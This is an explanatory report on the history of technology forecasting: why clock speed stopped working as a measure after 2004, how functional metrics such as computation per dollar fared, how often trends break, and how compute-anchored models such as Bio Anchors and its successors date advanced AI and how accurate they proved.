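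The clock speed was lower because the voltage stayed too high. Yu had warned that chips would need breakthroughs to get "way below 1 V", but the Pentium 4 still used about 1.2 to 1.4 volts. Slow progress in manufacturing wasn't the cause, since Yu expected features 100 nanometres wide in 2006 and Intel had already reached its 65-nanometre generation.

Performance is harder to compare because MIPS figures depend on the program. The hardware site AnandTech cites a Swedish study that found that performance grew by an average of 41% a year between 1996 and 2004. If that rate had continued until 2006, performance would have risen 31-fold in ten years, well short of 50-fold. The X6800's two cores (complete processors on one chip) could in principle make up the difference, but only for software that kept both busy.

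In 1989, Yu and colleagues at Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would contain several general-purpose processors working in parallel. By 1996, Yu had concluded that designers were finding enough parallelism inside a single processor, and he expected them to continue. Chips did eventually adopt the design predicted in 1989, but several years later than forecast.

### The race to 10 GHz

In 2000, a forecast of much higher clock speeds seemed reasonable. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* noted that Intel's previous basic design had started at 150 MHz and would end near 1.3 GHz, a nearly ninefold increase. It predicted that the new Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, at about 0.85 volts. The forecast depended heavily on that voltage, because a chip at 1.3 volts uses 2.3 times as much switching power as the same chip at 0.85 volts and the same clock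 speed.

Intel was saying much the same. At a conference in early 2002, it demonstrated a 4 GHz chip and said it had "positive indications" that the design could reach about 10 GHz. By November it was selling a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4, but two and a half years later its fastest chip ran at 3.8 GHz, only 24% faster. AnandTech reports that Intel had expected Prescott to reach 5 GHz. At 3.8 GHz, the chip gave off up to 115 watts, and leakage accounted for 35% to 50% of that, depending on the source.

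Intel had planned to follow Prescott with Tejas, which would start at 7 GHz or more. According to TechSpot, an early sample reportedly had a power rating of 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, compared with about 84 watts for a Prescott at the same speed. Intel cancelled Tejas and its server version in May 2004. That October it also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. It then turned to chips with several cores and more efficient designs based on its laptop processors.

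In 2005 AnandTech argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from Prescott's failure. It blamed the chip's overly long pipeline and said better insulating materials would soon control leakage. Manufacturers adopted these materials, and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) describes them as widely used, but clock speeds did not start rising quickly again. The new insulators mainly stop current from leaking through the transistor's control terminal. They don't remove the leakage that comes from a low threshold voltage, so supply voltages still couldn't fall as they once had.

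### How the industry cut its own forecasts

The ITRS was the semiconductor industry's shared plan, with contributors from chipmakers, suppliers and universities. Its forecasts covered about 15 years, so small changes in the expected growth rate greatly changed the forecast values for the final years.

| Roadmap | Expected annual growth in clock speed | Growth over 15 years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
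| Before 2001 | 41% | 173-fold |
| 2001 | 17% | 10.5-fold |
| 2007 | 8% | 3.2-fold |
| 2011 | 4% | 1.8-fold |

In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the group responsible for the clock forecasts, explains why they were first cut. Clock speed had been doubling with each generation because gates became 1.4 times as fast and designers reduced the number of gates in each pipeline stage by the same factor. The second gain couldn't continue, since a stage needs a minimum number of gates to do anything useful. The planners therefore expected clocks to speed up only as fast as the transistors, at about 17% a year.

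Power constraints led to the later cuts. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) attributes the change to 8% to a limit of 130 watts per chip. Engineers then found that even the slower improvement in transistors would cause too much leakage, which led to the cut to 4%.

The 2001 edition was still far too optimistic. Its year-by-year table had clock speed rising somewhat faster than 17% a year, from 1,684 MHz in 2001 to 5,631 MHz in 2006 and 28,751 MHz in 2016. The main reason to doubt these speeds was in the same edition's transistor table, which had the threshold voltage for high-performance chips falling from 0.19 volts to 0.003 volts by 2016 and leakage rising a thousandfold.

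The roadmap was also partly a set of targets, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in writing it. In 2007 the planners could already see that clock speeds were levelling off, but they kept some growth in the forecast because forecasting none might have discouraged research that other products needed. To keep power constant with 8% growth in clock speed, they also had to assume that the share of the chip switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

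Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, used these numbers in a chart of clock speed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, the points for 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap's 2002 update. Much of the chart's exponential curve was therefore an industry plan, which failed within a few years of the book's publication. This failure is evidence against using clock speed as the metric, but it doesn't settle Kurzweil's broader case, which relied on computation per dollar.

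### Clock speed, single programs and total output

After 2004, clock speed is a poor guide to processor performance unless we distinguish single-thread performance from total throughput. Single-thread performance is how fast one core runs a sequence of instructions. Total throughput is how much work all the cores on a chip complete together in a given time. The two were nearly the same on single-core chips.

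The National Research Council found that clock speed had stalled by the late 2000s, with IBM's 4.7 GHz POWER6 as a possible exception. Gates were still getting faster, but Danowitz and colleagues found that designers had gone back to doing more work in each pipeline stage because very short cycles wasted energy.

Single-thread performance kept rising, but more slowly. According to the National Research Council, it grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004. But the Swedish estimate of 41% a year for 1996 to 2004 suggests that the slowdown began earlier, while clock speeds were still climbing.

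The scores that AnandTech lists for three Pentium 4s on SPECint2000, a set of test programs, show how much of the growth came from the clock:

| Period | Clock speed | Score per MHz | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2002 | × 2.04 | × 1.02 | × 2.08 |
| 2002 to early 2005 | × 1.24 | × 1.15 | × 1.43 |

In the first period, clock speed predicted performance very well because performance per MHz hardly changed. In the second, performance per MHz rose faster, but this made up for only part of the slowdown in clock speed growth. To double the score again, the chip would have needed 61% more performance per MHz, but it gained 15%.

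Danowitz and colleagues found that later designs improved single-core performance with each new generation up to 2011, even at the same clock speed and with the same amount of fast on-chip memory. But the benchmark they used overstates some of this progress. Scores on Libquantum, one of its programs, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers got better at handling the program's main loop. Many testers also used a setting that could spread a supposedly single-core test over several cores.

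### Why more cores helped only some programs

Several simple cores can do more work than one complicated core on the same power. The National Research Council used Intel's data to compare the Pentium 4 with the much older i486, after allowing for improvements in manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power. A designer could therefore run 23 cores like the i486 on the power of one Pentium 4 and get almost four times the total throughput.

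That comparison assumes that the work can be divided evenly among all 23 cores. Suppose only a fraction $p$ of a program can be divided, and the rest has to run on one core. If a small core would take one hour to run the whole program alone, the 23 cores together take

$$(1 - p) + \frac{p}{23}$$

hours, while the Pentium 4 takes one-sixth of an hour. The small cores finish first only if $p$ is above 87%. With $p$ at 50%, they take about three times as long as the Pentium 4. This still flatters the small cores, because it leaves out the time and power they need to exchange data.

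Sun Microsystems accepted this trade-off in its Niagara server processor, which could run 32 threads at once. AnandTech reports that in Sun's own demonstration, Niagara was more than four times slower than a conventional processor on a single-threaded program. The design was still reasonable for a large database serving many users at once, since each request could run separately, but it would have been a bad choice for most desktop software of the time.

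When chipmakers added cores instead of raising clock speeds, programmers had to do much of the work of making software faster. A higher clock speed usually made an old program run faster without any changes, but to use more cores, someone often had to rewrite the program so that its parts could run at the same time. Some tasks are hard to split this way because each step needs the result of the one before. Shekhar Borkar of Intel estimated that two smaller processors could give 70% to 80% more performance, compared with 40% from one larger processor. AnandTech replied that the 40% gain applied to a wide range of software without costly changes, while the larger gain came easily in only a few applications.

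The limit on power that flattened clock speed in 2004 also kept single programs from speeding up at their old rate, so the metric was not the only thing that failed. The flat clock curve was a fairly good warning of slower progress for someone running a program that couldn't be divided, but it made progress look much worse than it was for someone running a large web service.

Adding cores didn't remove the limit on power either. The National Research Council expected power to restrict multi-core systems within a decade, because simplifying the cores could cut the energy per instruction by a factor of about ten at most. It saw more promise in specialised chips. In one estimate it cites, a supercomputer for climate modelling would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with general-purpose ones. Neural networks also suit specialised chips because much of their arithmetic can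 run in parallel, so AI accelerators could keep gaining performance long after clock speeds had levelled off.

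## Which measures survived changes of technology?

The measures that lasted longest describe what a technology does for its users, such as the light it gives or the calculations it completes, rather than how it works. After transistors replaced vacuum tubes, computers could still be compared by additions per second but not by number of tubes. Forecasters have known this since at least the 1960s. But a measure can survive a change of technology while its trend changes sharply, so choosing a good metric doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

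### Measuring the function

In the 1960s, the American physicist and economist Robert Ayres promoted a forecasting method called the envelope curve. One kind of device usually improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its physical limits, which forms an S-curve on a graph. Its replacement starts a new S-curve. The marketing site MarketingProfs describes the envelope as the line that touches each of these curves in turn. A forecaster extends the envelope instead of the newest S-curve, and so assumes that engineers will find another replacement in time.

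Ayres (2006), in *Turning Point*, gave inertia as the strongest reason to expect economic growth to continue, because past trends are more likely to carry on than not. AnandTech's forecast of 10 GHz processors relied on much the same reasoning, and the trend broke within a few years. An envelope curve, which tracks one metric across successive technologies, helps a forecaster only if the next device improves the same metric as the last one.

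Joseph Martino's textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* (1993) gave rules for choosing the metric behind a forecast. The metric should be measurable, represent the state of the art, and apply to every technical approach to the task. Forecasters also need enough historical data, all from the same stage of development, so that they don't compare a laboratory prototype with a product on sale. Nominal horsepower did not represent the state of the art, and the tube count did not apply to every approach.

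Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, made the idea systematic by sorting technologies by what they handle (matter, energy or information) and what they do with it, such as storing, transporting or transforming it. Each metric measures a useful output, usually divided by a resource that users give up to get it. For a battery, the metrics are watt-hours per kilogram, per litre or per dollar.

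| Function | Metric | Period | Progress per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing energy | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% |
| Transporting energy | Watts × kilometres | 1889–2005 | 13.2% |
| Transporting energy | Watts × kilometres per dollar | 1889–2005 | 4.3% |
| Transforming energy | Watts per litre | 1881–2002 | 4.6% |
| Transporting information | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% |
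| Transforming information | Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% |

These trends continued through large changes of technology. Lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones, and high-voltage direct current began to replace alternating current on long power lines, with no obvious jump in either trend. Of the 14 metrics in Koh and Magee's two papers, only engine power per dollar seemed to stall, with very little progress in 60 years. Koh and Magee suggest that requirements for fuel economy, quietness and cleaner exhaust had added to the cost. If so, engines were still improving in ways this metric leaves out.

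The right metric depends on what users give up as well as on the function they need. Lithium batteries were far better than lead-acid per kilogram, but in 2005 no battery had yet beaten lead-acid per dollar. A phone designer would therefore have seen much more progress in batteries than someone buying backup power for a building. For power lines, power multiplied by distance doubled every five or six years, while the same quantity per dollar took about 16 years to double.

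### Computation per dollar since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) applies a functional measure to 253 devices, from pencil and paper to microprocessors. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. At that speed, a million standard computations take 278 hours, and Nordhaus puts the cost at $458 in 2006 dollars. The typical computer of 2000–06 did the same million computations for about a hundred-millionth of a cent, including the cost of buying and running the machine.

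The table converts Nordhaus's estimates, which are continuous rates, into ordinary annual percentages.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computation per year |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

Computation per dollar applies equally well to every row, but its trend broke around 1944. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the earlier trend would have expected computation to be 11% cheaper by 1965, but it became more than 6,000 times cheaper. (In another of Nordhaus's calculations, early progress was nearer 3% a year, which would have improved the forecast only slightly.) The move from tubes to transistors, however, hardly shows in the table. Engineers replaced the basic component both times, so a forecaster can't tell from a change of component alone whether the trend will break.

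Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots calculations per second per $1,000 through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil saw a single curve that keeps getting steeper, whereas Nordhaus found a nearly flat line followed by a steep one. Kurzweil's curve implies that growth should keep accelerating, but Nordhaus's break suggests that the rate can change suddenly and might do so again.

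It did change after 2005, though less suddenly. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the work to 2022 using successive versions of the SPEC test programs, which score both throughput and the speed of a single task. This report converts the paper's rates from base-10 logarithms to ordinary percentages.

| Test | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
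| Whole-number arithmetic, throughput | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Whole-number arithmetic, single task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Floating-point arithmetic, throughput | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Floating-point arithmetic, single task | 30% | 17% | cost rose 15% |
| Graphics processors (GPUs), from 2006 | – | 28% | 17% |

Each figure is the annual fall in cost per unit of performance. The GPU row measures performance in FLOP/s instead of finished tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI developers and the chip shortages of the pandemic helped push up the cost of single-task floating-point work. Computation per dollar survived the stall in clock speed as a measure, but after 2015 its rate of improvement ranged from 17% a year to below zero, depending on the chip and the task.

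### Why the long curve looks smooth

Part of the smoothness comes from the scale of the graph. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that a chart covering ten or fifteen powers of ten looks fine even if each point is accurate only to within a factor of a thousand. Errors that large would hide a recent slowdown. Grace found that computing had recently been taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, up from four. The annual fall in price had slowed from 44% to 17%, close to what Coyle and Hampton later found for throughput before 2005 and for GPUs after 2015.

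A long trend can also hide a very large error in its level. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a 2001 Nordhaus chart is about seven powers of ten away from other sources and appears to be mislabelled. The error doesn't affect the growth rate, but anyone using the chart to forecast when a dollar will buy a particular amount of computation would start from a figure that is wrong by a factor of about ten million.

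Researchers also choose which machines to include in hindsight. Koh and Magee fitted their trends to the highest value in each period, so a new technology doesn't affect the trend until it beats the old one. Kurzweil's source note, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, lists magazine articles, online chronologies and an Army history, which are the kinds of sources that tend to cover successful machines.

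The choice of metric may involve even more hindsight. In 1889 Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test, far faster than any other method of the time. Cards counted per hour was then a sensible output metric for a census office. The tabulator couldn't subtract or multiply, and computers later made card counting a minor job, so nobody now draws a century-long chart of it. Calculations per second looks like the obvious choice today because computers went on to do many things with arithmetic.

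None of this can account for most of the improvement. Nordhaus fitted the trends to 235 devices, including many that set no records, and selecting favorable machines can't produce a more than trillion-fold fall in cost. But hindsight makes choosing the right metric in advance look easier than it was, and it probably hides some of the irregularities in the trends.

### Watts and light bulbs

For most of the twentieth century, people chose light bulbs by wattage, the amount of power a bulb uses. They could also judge brightness by wattage, because nearly all household bulbs were incandescent, meaning they gave light by heating a wire until it glowed. A 60-watt bulb gave about 800 lumens, the unit of visible light. Watts were an input metric that converted to light at a fairly steady rate of about 13 lumens per watt.

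A light-emitting diode (LED) bulb gives the same 800 lumens for about 9 watts, or nearly 90 lumens per watt. A shopper who judged brightness by watts would have expected a much dimmer bulb. Lighting had been getting more efficient for a long time, by 3.6% a year on Koh and Magee's estimate, but watts were still a useful guide to brightness in homes as long as most people used the same kind of bulb.

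Manufacturers solved the problem by printing "60-watt equivalent" on the box. The label means that the bulb gives as much light as an old 60-watt bulb, so it is an output metric in familiar units. It works because anyone with the right equipment can measure the light from both bulbs, and because shoppers remember the old one.

Equivalent watts also preserve the old bulbs' uneven efficiency. An ordinary 100-watt incandescent gives about 1,600 lumens, twice as much as a 60-watt one, because larger filaments are more efficient. A "100-watt equivalent" LED therefore gives twice the light of a "60-watt equivalent", though the stated wattage is only 67% higher. The equivalence also covers only total light, so a spotlight and a bare bulb can both give 800 lumens but light a desk very differently. Effective compute in AI is the same kind of equivalence, since it measures better algorithms by the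 extra computation an older algorithm would have needed.

### Joining old and new measures

To establish an equivalence, someone has to compare the new product with the old one directly. Over long periods this is often impossible, since nobody can run a 2017 benchmark on ENIAC. Chain-linking instead compares them indirectly, through a series of overlapping products. Suppose computer B is four times as fast as A on an old test, and C is five times as fast as B on a new test. C is then rated 20 times as fast as A, although A and C never ran the same test.

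The answer depends on which computer links the two tests. Suppose extra cores raise scores only on the new test. A computer with more cores than B might match B on the old test but do much better on the new one, so that C is only twice as fast as this computer. Linking through it makes C eight times as fast as A instead of 20. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the tests measure different things.

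Nordhaus found that two sets of benchmarks ranked 30 personal computers from 1998–99 in nearly the same order but gave different rates of progress. Performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one set and 27% on the other, and the publishers couldn't explain the difference. Over ten years, those rates would give improvements of about 45-fold and 11-fold. Indexes that combine AI tests of different difficulty also depend on the systems used to link the tests.

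Small errors in the links can add up, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain against its starting point. A 1.7 GHz Dell, timed on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The chained index gave 410 billion. The two figures are close despite more than a century of changing tests, but the check covers only arithmetic, the one job that both a clerk and a modern computer can do. The later tests include programs such as crash simulations, which a clerk could not have done. Nordhaus thinks an index built around today's tasks would show even faster progress.

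When old and new products remain on sale together, an index also needs a weight for each. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people did on GPUs, so they tried three assumptions about the GPU share. If it started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the combined cost of computation fell by 4% a year after 2015. If it grew by 30% a year, the cost fell by 17% a year. If it matched the share among the world's top 500 supercomputers, the cost fell by 13% a year.

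The 17% result also shows how weights can add to measured progress. It is slightly faster than the fall for GPUs alone, though one would expect an average of GPUs and ordinary processors to lie between the two. Shifting weight from the more expensive product to the cheaper one lowers the average even if neither price changes. Buyers who switch do save that money, but the size of the switch here was an assumption.

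### How often trends break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a metric stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, reaching 800 would normally take 100 years. Reaching it in five would be a jump of 95 years.

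| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Number of jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10 years | 20 of 38 | 88 |
| More than 100 years | 15 of 38 | 39 |
| More than 100 years and clearly off the trend | 12 of 38 | 14 |

Of the trends, 32% had a large, clear jump. This is a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

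The counts also depend heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons put energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, but they brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of a transatlantic message 2,085 years ahead of its trend, while telecommunications bandwidth times distance shows no jump of even ten years. For the size of Royal Navy battleships, the count depends on the curve used for the trend. There are as many as eleven jumps with a linear or exponential trend, but none with a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

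AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, but in none of the six trends it classed as proxies for product performance. This is weak evidence that performance measures are smoother, because there were only six such trends and they were chosen without a formal procedure.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger when the trend is slow. A tenfold improvement equals less than five years of progress at a continuous growth rate of 50% a year, but 230 years at 1%. This may partly explain why the study found no ten-year jump in computer chess or image recognition, even with AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012. A jump of less than ten years in a fast-moving field can still matter a great deal to users.

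Some jumps also changed the rate of later progress. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but the pace increased to 5.7 degrees a year around the time a new material appeared in 1987. A forecaster who corrected for the jump but kept the old slope would soon have made predictions that were too low.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 competing technologies in four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) and found little support for the S-curves behind Ayres's method. Most technologies improved in steps, with long periods of no progress, and rival technologies could overtake each other more than once or not at all. These findings are consistent with Koh and Magee's smooth trends if the steps in different technologies come at different times, because a line through the best product in each period will then look much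 smoother than the history of any one product.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how accurately extending a trend predicts technology costs. They collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each one, they chose past dates, fitted a trend to the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

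Their basic model assumes that the logarithm of cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus a random surprise. The expected squared error, relative to the variance of those yearly surprises, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of past changes used. The $\tau$ is there because surprises accumulate. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the slope, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. With five past changes, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at 20. Using 16 past changes instead of five roughly halves the error at 20 years.

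The paper's figures can also be used to convert cost errors into date errors. Transistor costs fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year and solar panel costs at 10%. Using all the available data, the formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.4 for transistors and 1.7 for solar panels. But solar costs fall more slowly, so the date for reaching a given price would be off by about 5.6 years, compared with 1.8 for transistors. Real errors were around 40% larger than the formula gives, because an unexpected change in one year tended to continue into the next.

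Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks in trends happen, but are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced so far, instead of from the date. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found it only slightly more accurate than a trend over time, because production also tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

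Forecasting a new technology is probably harder than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at their full histories, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had risen. Second, their data follow the cost of particular products, and one of the 53 is the black-and-white television. A good forecast of its price would have counted as a success even if most buyers wanted colour by then.

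## How do compute-anchored models turn computation into a date for advanced AI?

A compute-anchored model estimates how much computation developers would need to train an advanced AI system and how quickly the computation they can afford is growing. The forecast date is when affordable computation reaches the requirement. The best-known example, a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors, had a median date of around 2050. Its forecast of physical computing power has held up fairly well, but it badly underestimated how fast the capability gained per unit of computation would rise. Its successors differ mainly in how they treat that conversion rate.

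### Anchors for the requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would take, so she started from the human brain, which performs very roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. She assumed a transformative system would need about ten times as much, since AI designs were probably less efficient than brains. Judging by the neural networks of the time, a system of that size would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the internal values set during training.

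The training compute is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second of experience, $H$ is the length of one training example in seconds, and $D$ is the number of examples. Cotra estimated $D$ from the number of parameters, using trends in existing networks. Her biggest uncertainty was $H$, which she calls the effective horizon length. A system that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns how to master new skills might need months of experience before anyone can tell whether it did well.

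Suppose the system needs $3 \times 10^{14}$ examples, about one per parameter. Training takes about $10^{31}$ FLOP if each example lasts three seconds and about $10^{38}$ if each lasts a year. These match Cotra's median estimates for short and long horizons, so uncertainty about the length of an example alone can change the compute estimate by a factor of about ten million.

She also used three anchors that follow this recipe less closely. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s by the billion seconds in 32 years of life, then by roughly another thousand, because AI systems need far more data than people do. The genome anchor assumes the system has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, and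 that $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time, each performing $10^4$ FLOP/s. Over $10^{16}$ seconds, that comes to $10^{41}$ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
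| Medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumed no TAI this century. The weights are her own judgements. She also ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to $10^{27}$. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative system.

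### The crossing calculation

AlphaStar's cost works out at about $10^{17}$ operations per dollar. At that price, the medium-horizon requirement would cost around 2,500 times the annual output of the world economy. Bio Anchors projected that the requirement would become affordable as hardware gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

Write $S$ for spending on the training run, $P$ for operations per dollar, $A$ for the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and $R$ for the requirement with 2020 methods. Developers can afford the system when $S \times P \times A$ reaches $R$, or in logarithms,

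$$\log S + \log P + \log A \geq \log R.$$

If each quantity on the left grows by a steady multiple every year ($m_S$, $m_P$ and $m_A$), the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R / M_0)}{\log_{10} m_S + \log_{10} m_P + \log_{10} m_A},$$

where $M_0$ is the physical compute of the largest training run at the start.

Two terms in this formula determine the conversion rate. $R$, the computation one transformative system takes with today's methods, sets its starting level, and $A$ sets its growth. Bio Anchors assumed that this growth follows a fixed trend with a ceiling, as the last two columns of the table show. A requirement that halves every two to three and a half years corresponds to algorithmic progress of 22% to 41% a year.

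The largest training runs of 2020 were roughly 12 orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, closing that gap takes $12/0.556$, or about 22 years, which gives a date of 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.029 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes $12/1.029$, or about 12 years, which gives 2032. An error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by just under one year at the faster rate.

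Bio Anchors gave later dates than 2042 partly because it assumed growth would slow, since algorithmic gains had limits and spending couldn't outgrow the world economy forever. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude by 2050 requires average growth of only 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra got a distribution of dates by comparing the compute available in each future year with the range of possible requirements under that year's algorithms. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists an 18% chance of TAI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra also published a conservative version with a median of 2090 and an aggressive one with a 45% chance of TAI by 2036.

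The inputs that determine how much compute is affordable had a large effect too. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put estimates from experienced tournament forecasters into Cotra's model and got about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster in that group gave 3.75%, so they evidently didn't believe the model even with their own estimates as inputs.

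### Two successors from 2023

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the fixed trends with a simulated economy. In his 2023 model, money and researchers produce better chips and algorithms, and AI systems take over a growing share of the research, which speeds up progress and leads to more automation. Growth in the conversion rate therefore depends on how much research people and AI systems do, rather than on the calendar. Davidson also replaced the single threshold with a gradual one. In his central estimate, moving from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another four. The median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

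Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, kept the simpler extrapolation but estimated the compute requirement differently. Its Direct Approach uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts a language model's errors from its size and amount of training data. As the errors shrink, a judge needs to read more text to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. The requirement is the compute at which a judge would need to read roughly a whole scientific paper to tell them apart. Epoch treats this as an upper bound because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating scientists' writing. It therefore moved the estimates down towards $10^{25}$ FLOP.

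The Direct Approach also treats algorithmic progress as uncertain. Each run of the simulation draws a growth rate at random, starting from an estimate for image recognition of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold), with an 80% range from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold. A second random number adjusts for the possibility that progress towards TAI is faster or slower than in image recognition. A third sets a limit $L$ on the total gain:

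$$A = L\left(1 - e^{-x/L}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the gain that the trend alone would give. $A$ is almost equal to $x$ while $x$ is far below the limit $L$, but when $x$ reaches $L$, $A$ is only 63% of $L$.

The simulations gave a median date of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. The range is wide because Epoch let both the requirement and the growth of the conversion rate vary. Bio Anchors treated the requirement as uncertain but used single values for the halving times. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. His own version had a median of 2036.

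### How the forecast has done since 2020

In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed how Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts had held up in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying heavily on John Crox's 2025 evaluation of Davidson's model. Alexander finds that both were close on spending and hardware prices. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed was about 30% a year and Epoch later estimated at 200%, or a tripling. They also left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the error. Effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had forecast.

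Dividing these totals by the algorithmic part gives physical compute growth of about 2.8-fold a year in the old models and 3.6-fold in Epoch's data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the error and physical compute for 23%. In the example with 12 orders of magnitude, correcting only the growth rate of physical compute shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, while correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens it to 13.

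Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a study of image classifiers, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, or 68% progress a year. She assumed a slower trend, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a transformative system. That adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between her rate and Epoch's on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the difference between the study's rate and Epoch's, although Alexander notes that measured progress depends heavily on how hard the task is.

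Bio Anchors also set ceilings on the total gain from better algorithms, and for the short-horizon anchor the ceiling was 100-fold over the whole century. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the gain by 2026 is already about 700-fold, so a forecaster who corrected the growth rate but kept the ceilings would soon have been wrong again.

### Was it only one wrong parameter?

Alexander thinks the framework worked and one bad estimate spoiled the result. There is good evidence for this, because much of AI's improvement since 2020 came from larger training runs, and Cotra's forecast of physical compute was good enough to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new kind of AI would make the whole calculation irrelevant, but that has not happened so far.

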